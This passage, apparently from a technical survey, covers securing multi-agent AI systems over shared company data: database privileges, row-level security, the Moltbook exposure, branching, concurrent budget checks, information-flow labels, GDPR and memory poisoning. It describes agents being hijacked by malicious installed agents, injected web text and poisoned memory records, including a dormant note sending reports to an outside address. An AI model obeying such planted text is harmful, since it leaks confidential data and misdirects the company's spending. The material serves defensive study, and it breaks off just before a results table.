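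Muruaga also compared the approach with a simplified simulation of SEAgent. Total attack success on InjecAgent was almost the same, at 29.2% for *Bounded Agents* and 29.5% for the simulation. The gap was larger on another benchmark, but the simulation left out SEAgent's full graph, so it probably understates how well SEAgent would do. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks, so neither defence has yet been tested against a determined outside attacker in a real company.

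### What an attacker gains by creating an agent

An attacker who can add an agent to the system can write its instructions directly, rather than hide text in a document and hope that an agent will read and obey it. In Ji and colleagues' front door example, the user installs a search agent from an outside developer and cannot see its instructions. The search agent has no access to the lock, but whenever the user searches for something, it asks the lock agent to open the door, and the lock agent complies. The attacker needs the user to install the agent only once, because it then stays in the system and other agents trust it.

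The attacker may even be an employee. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes an insider threat that requires only a configuration change, and anyone who assembles an agent's context can already make that change.

Systems such as Claude Code choose saved agents by their descriptions, so an attacker who can write a new agent's description could also direct work to that agent. If the description says the agent handles invoices, for example, other agents might send it confidential data with no further action by the attacker.

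Saved agents are a particular problem for both defences, because *Bounded Agents* keeps its history for one session and SEAgent starts a new graph after each round of work. Muruaga found that an attacker could read data in one session and send it out in another. Suppose a hostile web page leads C2 to save D with an instruction to email the contents of supplier_scores every night. When D runs, the session in which C2 read the page is over, so probably neither system would connect D's emails to the page. Hostile text that an agent stores for later is a similar problem.

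SEAgent's labels are a partial remedy. If every new saved agent starts as unverified, the rules prevent it from triggering anything above low sensitivity, either directly or through another agent. D could look up prices but probably not write them to the table until someone had read its instructions and marked it as trusted. Temporary children such as C1 would need a different rule, since they would finish before anyone could review them.

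## Permission to read and write databases that many agents share

When P passed permissions to its children, each grant included "table", meaning access to supplier_scores. This permission is too coarse for a table that several agents write to. D needs to replace yesterday's prices, but the same grant would let it delete everything C1 recorded from the invoices.

### Reading, adding, changing and creating

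PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a separate privilege for each kind of access. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a PostgreSQL manual chapter, lists SELECT for reading a table, INSERT for adding rows, UPDATE for changing existing rows and DELETE for removing them. An administrator can restrict the first three to particular columns. Some updates also require SELECT. For example, an agent that raises every score by five points needs both privileges, because each new value depends on the old one.

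Agents that share a table of results often need only SELECT and INSERT permissions. An agent that can add rows but not change or delete them cannot erase another agent's work, and it corrects a mistake by adding a newer row. The table grows faster and readers have to find the latest value, but the earlier values remain for anyone investigating an error.

Permission to create tables tends to get less attention, partly because creating a table changes no existing data. It is also harder to write a rule for, because an administrator has to grant it for a location without knowing what data the agent will later put there. Deciding who may read an invoice table is easier because the table already exists and someone knows what is in it.

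An agent can also share the tables it creates. According to Crunchy Data, the role that creates a table normally becomes its owner. At first, only the owner and the database's superusers can use the table, but the owner can grant access to others. Suppose C1 may read the invoices and create tables. It can copy the invoices into a new table, "price_history", and let D read that. A check that compares lists of table names would find nothing wrong, because D still has no permission for "invoices", even though D can now read the same confidential figures.

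The roles and rules on the company's existing server do not apply to a new database on a separate server. A sensible remedy is to have agents request tables and databases from a small program instead of creating them directly. The program can make the purchasing department the owner, apply the standard rules and give the agent only the privileges it needs.

### Row-level security in supplier_scores

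Privileges apply to a whole table or column. Row-level security adds a condition that the database checks for each row. Suppose C1 and D have separate logins, and supplier_scores records who wrote each row:

| supplier | basis | score | written_by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | past invoices | 82 | c1 |
| Birch | past invoices | 74 | c1 |
| Alder | current prices | 65 | d |
| Birch | current prices | 91 | d |

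Both agents should see every score but change only their own. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives a similar example, which translates to three commands:

```sql
ALTER TABLE supplier_scores ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY read_all ON supplier_scores FOR SELECT USING (true);
CREATE POLICY change_own ON supplier_scores USING (written_by = current_user);
```

The first command alone would hide every row from both agents, because PostgreSQL then denies any access that no policy allows. The second makes all rows readable. The third lets an agent add, change or delete a row only if the row carries that agent's name. If D also has the ordinary privileges to read, add and change rows, the outcome is as follows.

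| What D tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the table | D sees all four rows |
| Set every score to 100 | D's two rows change, with no error |
| Change C1's score for Alder | Nothing changes, with no error |
| Add a row under C1's name | The database returns an error |

Without errors, D might wrongly conclude that it had updated all four rows and report this to its user, so the harness should tell D how many rows changed.

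The table's owner normally bypasses row policies, and superusers always do. Only the owner can turn row security on or off, so an agent that created the table could turn it off for everyone. The TRUNCATE command empties a whole table regardless of row policies, so D should not have permission to use it.

The policy also requires a separate login for each agent. If C1's login lasts only as long as C1 does, next month's invoice reader will have a new name and be unable to correct C1's rows. The written_by column should probably name a lasting job, such as "invoice reader", with the run number in another column. A row policy can't check whether a score is deserved, so it would not stop C1 from obeying a hidden instruction to give an invoice's sender the highest score.

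### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he had not written any of the code and that AI had built the site from his design.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers, browsing the site as ordinary visitors, took only minutes to find a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Moltbook used Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Some Supabase keys are meant to be public, since they only identify the project and row-level security determines what their holders can do. Moltbook had not set up row-level security, so anyone with the key could read and write every table.

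When the researchers queried Moltbook's database for the names and secret keys of three agents, it returned them. The database held about 1.5 million agent keys, each of which allowed a stranger to take over an account, as well as 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In those conversations, some agents had shared keys for other services, including OpenAI's, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts on those services.

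Write access was the greater danger because any visitor could add instructions to a post that thousands of agents would later read. Wiz confirmed the write access by replacing the text of a live post with a harmless test message.

Moltbook fixed the problem in several rounds, the last just under three hours after Wiz reported it on January 31. Moltbook secured the tables of agents and owners 83 minutes after the report, and then the private messages and votes. Wiz found that it could still edit posts, and after Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found three more exposed tables. Each table that Moltbook overlooked stayed open because PostgreSQL tables have no row policies by default.

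A row-level security policy that let agents see only their own keys would have returned nothing to the researchers, and a rule like `change_own` would have protected the posts. Turning on row security without writing any policies would also have blocked the intrusion, but it would have hidden the site's content from visitors.

Row-level security checks which account is writing, but it would not have shown whether a language model or a person controlled that account. The 1.5 million agents belonged to some 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each. Nothing limited how fast someone could register agents, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending a simple web request.

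In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting autonomously from those directed by people. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post regularly. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classified as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which suggested human involvement. The rest were unclear. These shares are rough estimates, since a person's script can post on a steady schedule and an agent on an unreliable computer can post irregularly.

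Li also found that four accounts had produced about 32% of all comments, presumably under their own names, which a row policy would have allowed. A new policy also could not have cancelled keys that someone had already copied. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key, so the owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

Moltbook later introduced a test to verify that a poster was an AI. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the site briefly suspended an account called eudaemon_0 for failing it. The account had posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them less than five seconds after the previous one. It was very probably automated, so the test had rejected the kind of user Moltbook was meant for.

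Meta announced in March that it was acquiring Moltbook, according to *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of the registered accounts, had ever posted or commented by October.

### Giving each agent its own copy

Agents can also avoid damaging one another's work by not writing to the same table at all. With database branching, each agent gets a copy that it can change without affecting the original. The copy is cheap because the system does not duplicate the data. The branch and the original share what they have in common, and the system stores only later changes separately. An agent typically uses a branch like this:

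1. It creates a branch of the table or database.
2. It makes its changes there and tests the result.
3. The system lists the rows that differ between the branch and the original.
4. A person, program or agent merges the changes into the original or discards the branch.

In *BranchBench*, Ang and colleagues tested existing systems on five workloads: developing software, reproducing a failure, cleaning data, searching through sequences of changes, and running a simulation with 1,000 branches. No system completed all five at full size within the limit of two hours per workload.

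Neon and Dolt, the two most capable systems, had opposite weaknesses. Neon gives each branch its own computing process, which keeps reading fast. But it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Neon's hosted service also allowed only 20 active branches at once and finished 348 of the simulation's 1,000 steps. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but reading became up to 4,000 times slower than on Neon as branches and changes accumulated.

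Newer systems do much better. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, added commands for branching, comparing and merging to a database called MatrixOne. These are their results for a 100-gigabyte table with a primary key, a column that identifies each row:

| Operation | Git4Data | Ordinary SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the table | 0.2 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Compare after 1,000 changed rows | 0.19 seconds | 316 seconds |
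| Merge 1,000,000 changed rows | 16 seconds | 471 seconds |

The copy took up about 300 kilobytes, compared with 34 gigabytes for an ordinary one. On four of the *BranchBench* workloads, Git4Data was between 8 and 18.5 times as fast as DoltDB, a version of Dolt. In the simulation, 1,000 agents each created a branch and worked on it. Git4Data finished in 400 seconds, while DoltDB had not finished after two hours. With ten times as much data, Git4Data took 600 seconds.

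Most of the paper's authors work for MatrixOrigin, which develops MatrixOne. The 1,000 agents in *BranchBench* were program threads that sent prepared kinds of database commands, with no language model involved. The run is good evidence that copying uses few resources, but each agent worked only on its own branch, so the run did not test whether a database can merge the work of 1,000 agents.

### What a copy inherits and who reviews the merge

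A branch of a whole PostgreSQL database should start with the original's row policies, because PostgreSQL stores them in the database. The two sets of policies can then diverge. If an administrator later bars D from some rows of the original, the older, looser policy still applies on the branch, which keeps its copy of those rows until someone deletes the branch.

Copying a single table may be riskier. In Git4Data, the copy is a new table that inherits the original's columns and data, but Gou and colleagues do not mention row policies. If a database treats the copy like any other new table, the agent that made it owns it and no row policies apply. An administrator should test this before letting agents branch a table that contains restricted rows.

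*Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that branches databases, files and search indexes together, and makes a merge visible in all of them at the same time. The system completed all five *BranchBench* workloads, and a computing team at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, uses it. It keeps every branch's rows in the same underlying table and adds a filter to each query so that an agent sees only its own branch. Zhou and colleagues assume that every query passes through this filter, but an agent with an ordinary login to the underlying database could bypass it and read other agents' unfinished work, and might be able to change it.

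Merging a branch also requires someone or something to decide which changes to accept. Git4Data and Chronos both compare three versions of each row: the one from when the branch began, the one on the branch and the current original. Suppose C1 creates a branch when Alder's invoice score is 82. C1 changes it to 60 on the branch, while someone else changes the original to 85. Git4Data offers three settings for such a conflict. FAIL cancels the merge, SKIP keeps 85 and ACCEPT takes 60. The chosen setting applies regardless of which score is right. Chronos leaves the decision to an agent, a user or a policy that the application supplies.

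If only C1 has changed the score, there is no conflict, and both systems apply the change automatically, even if the new score is wrong.

A merge could also bypass the row policies. Gou and colleagues note that their commands are subject to the database's usual access control, which probably means that the database checks the permissions of whoever runs the merge. If P may change any row, C1 could use P as a confused deputy by altering D's scores on C1's branch and having P merge that branch into the original.

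The merging program should therefore check each changed row against the permissions of the agent that changed it. A person or a different agent should then review the result. A person can read 20 changed rows but not a million, so large merges also need automatic tests, for example that no supplier has vanished and no total has doubled. Gou and colleagues suggest that an agent could review the differences, but they call this idea unexplored. The reviewing agent would also read any hostile text that C1 had copied from an invoice.

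### Two agents and one budget

Gou and colleagues warn that two changes to different rows can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. This can also happen without branches. Suppose the purchasing department has 10,000 left in its budget, and two agents, X and Y, each want to place an order for 8,000.

| Step | X | Y | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees 10,000 left | | 10,000 |
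| 2 | | Sees 10,000 left | 10,000 |
| 3 | Spends 8,000 | | 2,000 |
| 4 | | Spends 8,000 | −6,000 |

Each agent checked the budget before ordering, and each order was within the limit that agent saw. Because each agent adds its own row, row-level security would not help and a merge would not detect a conflict. The third premise, that individually allowed actions are safe in combination, fails here even without an attacker or a mistake by a model.

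*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this *stale authorization*, meaning that a system acts on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed. A slow approval makes it more likely. If the manager takes an hour to approve X's order, Y could spend the money during that hour.

Access checks can rely on stale data in the same way. The PostgreSQL documentation describes this risk for policies that look up a user's clearance in a second table. Suppose an administrator lowers D's clearance and, in the same transaction, writes a secret discount into a row that D could read before. If D requests that row before the transaction finishes, using a command that locks the row for editing, the request waits. D may then receive the new contents even though the database checked D's old clearance. The administrator can prevent this by locking the clearance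 table during the change, but this makes other agents wait.

### Checking and spending in one step

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, sits between the agents and the database and closes the gap between the check and the purchase.

1. X asks to spend 8,000. MasuGate looks up which shared facts the rule depends on and which ones the purchase will change. Here both are the department's budget.
2. It locks that budget. Y's request has to wait, but agents that use other budgets can continue.
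3. It checks the rule against the current figure and finds 10,000.
4. It records the purchase before releasing the lock.
5. It does the same for Y, finds 2,000 and refuses.

The aim is a property that Peng and Wu call *policy-state serializability*. When agents act at once, the outcome must be the same as if they had acted one at a time in some order, with each action checked against the state left by the ones before it.

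In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. MasuGate allowed exactly 50. About 80 went through when the program read the budget, got a decision and then made the transfer without locking anything, whether it checked the rule itself or used Cedar, an established policy engine.

Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing department with limits on daily costs, team budgets and stock. Omnigent, an existing tool for governing agents, completed an average of 107.6 purchases, but only 66.2 were valid. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6, of which 59.0 were valid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid. The workload followed a script and used no language model, which is reasonable for a test of timing.

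The lock slows transfers only slightly. With 16 separate budgets, MasuGate handled about 89 transfers per second, the same as a check written by hand into the database transaction. A single lock on everything was somewhat faster when each transfer was nearly instant. When each transfer took an extra ten milliseconds, the single lock fell to 52.7 per second, while MasuGate handled 86.4, about 7% slower than the handwritten check.

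Purchases that wait for a person's approval are harder to protect, because holding the lock during an hour-long wait would block all other spending from that budget. MasuGate offers three ways to handle the wait. Peng and Wu compared them in a test where competing purchases arrived during a one-second wait for approval.

| Method | Competing purchase | Approvals that lost their basis | Unrelated work done during the wait, with 64 teams |
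|---|---|---|---|
| Check again after approval | Goes ahead | 100% | 18.0% |
| Hold the budget | Waits | 0% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the amount | Gets an immediate refusal if too little is left | 0% | 12.4% |

Checking again keeps the department within its budget, but the system may refuse an order that the manager has already approved. With a reservation, the system sets aside 8,000 for X as soon as X asks, and releases the money if the manager says no. This seems the best of the three methods for budgets and stock, although an agent that reserves far more than it needs could block other agents. The low percentages in the last column are partly due to delays in the prototype under heavy load.

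MasuGate also takes work to set up. For each kind of shared fact, a programmer has to write trusted code that reads it, changes it and declares what to lock. If the code omits something, the guarantee no longer holds. In return, later changes to the rules are easier. Five typical changes took 18 new or altered lines of policy and 4 of trusted code, while the handwritten version needed 22 lines of trusted code. A company with a single budget and a rule that never changes could use a handwritten transaction, which also allowed exactly 50 transfers.

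Like any enforcement point, MasuGate checks only the actions that pass through it. A branch merge would bypass the check unless it also went through MasuGate.

External payments are harder still, because a bank's system cannot take part in the company's database transaction. Peng and Wu propose reserving the money, sending the payment with a unique number so that a repeated request does not cause a second payment, and settling the reservation once the outcome is known. They have not yet built this part.

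## Confidential data in what agents derive from it

The privileges and row policies on supplier_scores determine who may read a row, but not what C1 may write in it. Suppose every employee can read the table and C1 can also read the confidential invoices. C1 adds the note "Birch has given us 14% off since March". A warehouse clerk who cannot open the invoices can now learn about the discount, although neither C1 nor the clerk has broken an access rule.

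Derived data is anything made from other data, such as a copy, a total, a score or a summary. The note is derived data, and so is Alder's score of 82. The clerk can learn something about Alder's prices from the score, but much less than about Birch's prices from the note.

This leak results from two permissions that are harmful only in combination, so the third premise fails. Neither permission is too broad, because C1 needs the invoices to calculate the scores and the table to publish them. No attacker tricked C1, so a search for hostile text would find nothing.

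### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each item of data, passes the label on to whatever someone makes from that item, and checks the label before the result goes anywhere. With three labels, ordered public < internal < confidential, it needs two rules:

label(result) = strictest label among the inputs

an item may enter a destination only if label(item) ≤ label(destination)

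Every employee can read supplier_scores, so the table counts as internal. Suppose P also calculates a delivery score from the warehouse's records and combines all three scores into a ranking.

| Item | Made from | Label | Allowed in supplier_scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's price score | Public price lists | Public | Yes |
| P's delivery score | Internal warehouse records | Internal | Yes |
| C1's invoice score | Confidential invoices | Confidential | No |
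| P's ranking | All three scores | Confidential | No |

The rules would have kept C1's note out of the table, but they would also have kept out the ranking, which the manager wanted to share.

A label can also list the people who may read an item. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of two documents, one open to users A, B and C and the other to B, C and D. Only B and C may read something made from both:

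{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, distinguishes these confidentiality labels from integrity labels. Integrity labels, such as "unverified" in SEAgent, record how trustworthy data is.

### Why nearly everything ends up confidential

Labels only ever get stricter as agents combine data. Suppose 5% of a company's items are confidential and an agent makes each new item from ten existing ones, chosen at random. The share of new items that are confidential is

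1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If other agents then make items from ten of these each, the share rises to

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

After two steps, the labels hardly distinguish one item from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Employees who need the results will soon look for a way around the system.

Language models make the problem worse. When ordinary software adds two numbers, the sum takes the stricter of their two labels, regardless of what else is in memory. In a language model, any token of the input may influence any token of the output, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF*. If C1 reads forty invoices and a public price list and then writes "Alder delivers on Tuesdays", a reader can't tell from the sentence which document the fact came from. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, one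 can only assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Under that assumption, everything C1 writes in a session after opening an invoice has to be treated as confidential.

Štorek and colleagues try to measure how much a passage of the input influences a model's output, instead of assuming that it does. They slightly alter the numbers that represent the passage and calculate how much the model's probabilities for the next token change. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the model recommends the applicant. They estimate that the hidden instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's own criteria.

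The method is better at finding prompt injection than at finding leaks. Štorek and colleagues tested how often it ranked a run with a violation above one without, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over six models, it scored between 0.75 and 0.92 on two benchmarks of prompt injection, depending on how many passages it considered, but only 0.64 to 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks. They also told the scoring program which passages were private.

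The underlying measure provably does not understate the influence of very small changes to an input. A company would need a stronger guarantee before marking a summary "public", because a different price on an invoice is not a very small change. For now, the method is more useful for choosing which outputs a person should check.

### Who may approve a release

To publish the ranking, the manager needs declassification, a deliberate decision to give an item a less strict label than the rules would. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, cites earlier work that sorts release policies by what someone releases, who may release it, where and when. For the ranking, a policy might let the head of purchasing release the order of the suppliers, without any amounts, in supplier_scores once the quarter's invoices are complete.

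Whoever is responsible for the source data should decide whether to approve the release. Permission to read the invoices does not include permission to publish them, so neither C1 nor P should be able to approve it. If the ranking also drew on personnel records, the head of personnel would have to agree too.

A language model can help with the decision, but most designs do not let it approve a release alone. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to relevant evidence, but whether the data may leave depends on fixed conditions. *Agent libOS* lets a model block a release or refer it to someone else, but not approve one. This restriction seems right, since wrongly allowing a release may permanently reveal a secret, while wrongly blocking one causes a delay.

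An attacker may also try to make an agent release confidential data. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that permits an otherwise forbidden disclosure only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to disclose. Under this policy, P could not email the ranking to a supplier after reading that supplier's brochure, even if the manager had asked for a reply to every brochure.

*Agent libOS* ties each release to one agent, one destination, the exact content and the versions of the sources, and each release can be used only once. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless ranking and then add the prices. But if D updated the ranking every night, someone would have to approve it every night, which risks consent fatigue. Regular releases need a standing rule that software can check.

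### Release rules inside a database

A common rule is to release a figure only if it combines data from enough people or companies. Access control cannot express this rule. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) explains that an access policy depends on the database and the person asking, whereas a data-flow policy also depends on how a query combines the rows. In one of the paper's examples, a policy removes any result based on fewer than three people if a member of the public runs the query.

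Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, develops this into a fuller policy language. For the supplier comparison, a rule could look like this:

```
SOURCE invoices SINK supplier_scores
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT invoices.supplier) >= 3
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

C1 could still read every invoice. But when a query writes data from the invoices to supplier_scores, the database would leave out any row based on fewer than three suppliers. It would include the average price of steel across five suppliers but not Alder's own invoice score. The rule therefore suits market averages but is too strict for a table that compares individual suppliers. The language can also limit the values that a query writes, so the company might allow scores only in steps of 20.

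To apply such a rule, the database has to know which rows contributed to each result. This is harder than it sounds, because a database can carry out the same query in several ways. Suppose a result combines Alder's entry in the supplier list, a, with two of its invoices, b₁ and b₂. The database can match the entry to each invoice and then add up, or add up the invoices first:

a·b₁ + a·b₂ = a·(b₁ + b₂)

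Under a rule that counted inputs, the left side would have four and the right side three, although the result is the same. Summers avoids this by always applying the rules to the expanded form on the left.

Keeping a full list of contributing rows can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers's program, Passant, instead rewrites the query so that the database checks the rule while it calculates the result. In tests on five database systems, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, this added almost no time on average. Summers expected queries to be slowest when the rules removed no rows, so the speed tests used only rules of that kind. The tests therefore don't show how often realistic rules would block legitimate work.

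*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with asking a language model whether a query breaks a rule. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per check and scored only 0.4 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but the tested models were also given only the query, the rule and the first 100 rows of the result, while the rule concerned the underlying data. In another of Summers's tests, GPT-5.2 had to spot forbidden changes to a record's status, which it could judge from the request itself. It made no mistakes in 1,000 updates but was about a hundred times slower than Passant.

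Summers and Wu worked on all three papers, so the approach has no independent evidence yet. Passant also checks only one query at a time. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel expenses and then for the same total without one employee. If the answers are 48,200 and 45,900, that employee claimed 2,300. Both totals cover many people, so both would pass a rule on minimum group size.

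The database also cannot track data once it leaves. If C1 reads the invoices into its context and writes a paragraph about them, the database receives text with no connection to any invoice. Ang and colleagues argue that the same policy should apply whether information moves through a query, a file or a prompt, but they describe this as a goal for research. For now, a company can have C1 calculate scores with database queries, which Passant can check, and treat any free text that C1 writes as confidential.

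### Checking what leaves the agent

Other systems apply labels in the software around the agent. Costa and colleagues built one at Microsoft called FIDES, which is designed to keep the agent's context from becoming confidential.

1. A tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's context has, for example an invoice.
2. FIDES stores the invoice in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
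3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. The label goes with it, and FIDES checks the label before the tool runs.
4. If the model needs to know something about the invoice, it can put a question to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

The answer's label includes its form, so a company can choose to release yes-or-no answers but not free text. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) values, enough to work out most invoice totals. A company that releases such answers should therefore also limit how many an agent can request.

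FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With its security rules switched on, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

They consider that comparison unfair because it lets the undefended agent act freely, while a real company would have someone approve its important actions. Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. With the o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent without labels that needed approval for every important action. These models are old, and the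 benchmark mainly tests prompt injection, so the results are better evidence of how much labels limit an agent than of how well they protect summaries.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia. They argue that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so it is better to ask a person about each action than to relabel the data permanently. Asking each time is sensible for an unusual email but would not work for D's nightly updates.

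*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer test of derived data. Its system, FlowSeal, labels records by source and intercepts every action that writes or shares data. If necessary, a separate language model compares the protected records with the proposed text, so FlowSeal can detect paraphrases as well as copies. This model does not receive the agent's conversation, which makes it harder for an outsider to manipulate it into allowing a release.

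With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked across eight kinds of attack. In one attack, which disguised the request as ordinary teamwork, the leak rate fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. FlowSeal scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences, which seems a small loss. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, and they assumed all the tools worked correctly.

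None of these systems prevents every leak. FIDES, for example, controls where data goes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If P asks Birch for a new quote only when Alder's invoices exceed a certain amount, Birch can learn something about Alder's prices from the request. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would rule out almost any outside action after an agent had read a secret.

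### What the GDPR asks of the copies

If the derived data concerns people, the law also limits what a company may do with it. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). The data must also be relevant and limited to what those purposes require (data minimisation).

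A large supplier's prices are not personal data, but its invoices may name a salesperson, and a supplier may be a self-employed individual. If C1 copies the salesperson's name into supplier_scores, the name is still personal data, and comparing suppliers does not require it. If the sales department later used the table to find people to recruit, that would probably be incompatible with the original purpose. Requiring a minimum group size for totals helps with data minimisation, but a total can still be personal data if someone can work out one person's share.

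Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published the guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* in 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD wants clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long. Keeping data "just in case" can conflict with data protection principles. When one agent serves several purposes, data stored for one may be used for another, so the company may need to separate the agent's memory by purpose. The law firm Pearl Cohen lists filtering and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, among the guide's other measures.

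The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for the UK's version of the GDPR, published a report on agents in January 2026. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance. The ICO warns that because agents' work is open-ended, it is tempting to define the purposes for processing personal data too broadly. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to set a specific purpose for each activity. A company could write "comparing this quarter's suppliers", for example, rather than "supporting the purchasing department", which would allow almost anything.

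Lewis Silkin also recommends least privilege as a way to minimise data. Least privilege limits what C1 can read, but C1 has to read whole invoices to do its job, and the table needs far less information than they contain. The company therefore needs a separate limit on what C1 may write.

The company must also be able to justify the copies later. Osborne Clarke, also a law firm, reads the Spanish guide as requiring companies to understand which sources an agent consulted, how it transformed the data and what remained at the end. With only a "confidential" label on C1's note, the company would know to protect the note but not whose invoice it came from.

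## Stored records that steer later agents

C1's note about Birch's discount was a problem because it could reveal a secret. Stored text can also change what other agents do. Suppose that C2, while looking up prices, reads a page on Birch's website and saves a note that Birch is the company's preferred steel supplier, though nobody at the company decided that. Three weeks after C2 finishes, another agent preparing a steel order finds the note and puts Birch at the top of its list.

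The ordering agent never visited Birch's website. It holds only the permissions that its task requires, and its user may never have heard of C2. This case contradicts the fourth premise, that the effects of a permission end when the permission does, because C2's permission to write expired weeks before its note influenced an order.

### Why stored text is harder to contain than a message

Memory poisoning means planting records in an agent's stored memory to influence later runs. It often begins with prompt injection. An injected instruction normally works only while the hostile page containing it is in the model's context, but a poisoned record needs to be written successfully only once. After that, the memory system supplies the text to later agents, often with no sign of where it came from.

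Most protections against hostile messages act too early or apply to the wrong agent. A filter on incoming web pages does not examine text from the company's own memory. Cancelling C2's token has no effect on the note. Attenuation limited what C2 could do, but the note influences how the ordering agent uses its own permissions, which may include some that C2 never had, such as permission to spend money.

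Unlike poisoning a model's training data, memory poisoning doesn't change the model itself, so deleting the right record can undo the damage.

### From a web page to an order

The note about Birch goes through four stages before it affects an order.

1. **Writing.** Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which an agent comes to save something. It may obey an explicit request to remember it, or follow a standing instruction from its developer to save whatever seems useful. It may summarise a long session to free up space, which engineers call compaction. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. C2 was following a standing instruction.
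2. **Storage.** The memory system may keep the note word for word, shorten it, merge it with other notes or break it down into separate facts.
3. **Retrieval.** Some systems load stored memory at the start of every session. Others search for records that resemble the current request, so a note about steel suppliers is likely to turn up when someone orders steel.
4. **Effect.** The model reads the note along with the request, and may follow it or ignore it.

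The process can then repeat. If the ordering agent saves a record of its purchase "from Birch, the preferred supplier", the memory contains a second record that supports the first but has no visible connection to the website. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) calls this "propagation" and uses "persistence" for cases in which the original record survives and reappears.

An attack fails if any stage fails, so its overall success rate is a product:

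P(effect) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(followed, if retrieved)

A high rate of successful writing is therefore weak evidence of danger unless the later rates are high too.

### Openly harmful, split and dormant records

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, sort poisoned records by when the harm becomes visible. In the purchasing department's memory, the three kinds could look like this:

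| Kind of record | Example | When a check could detect the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | A note that every order must go to Birch at any price | When an agent saves the note |
| Split | Separate notes that the company has two supplier lists, that the newer one takes priority, and that only Birch is on it for steel | When an agent retrieves the notes together |
| Dormant | A note that the quarterly price report also goes to a certain outside address | When an agent prepares that report |

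Each of the split notes could be true and useful. The dormant note has no effect for most of the year, and some companies do send reports to an outside accountant.

Gao and colleagues ran 1,227 test cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used three types of memory, which stored text as intact pieces, separate facts or layered summaries. In each case, they planted one or more records and later gave the agent a task designed to make it retrieve them. Without a defence, the agent did what the attacker wanted 62.6% of the time on average. The rate was 54.7% for GPT-4o and 66.9% for GPT-5, so the newer model was no safer. Records that arrived through a tool or from another agent did more damage than those from a user, which is a concern for systems in which agents mostly write for one another.

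They then compared defences. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

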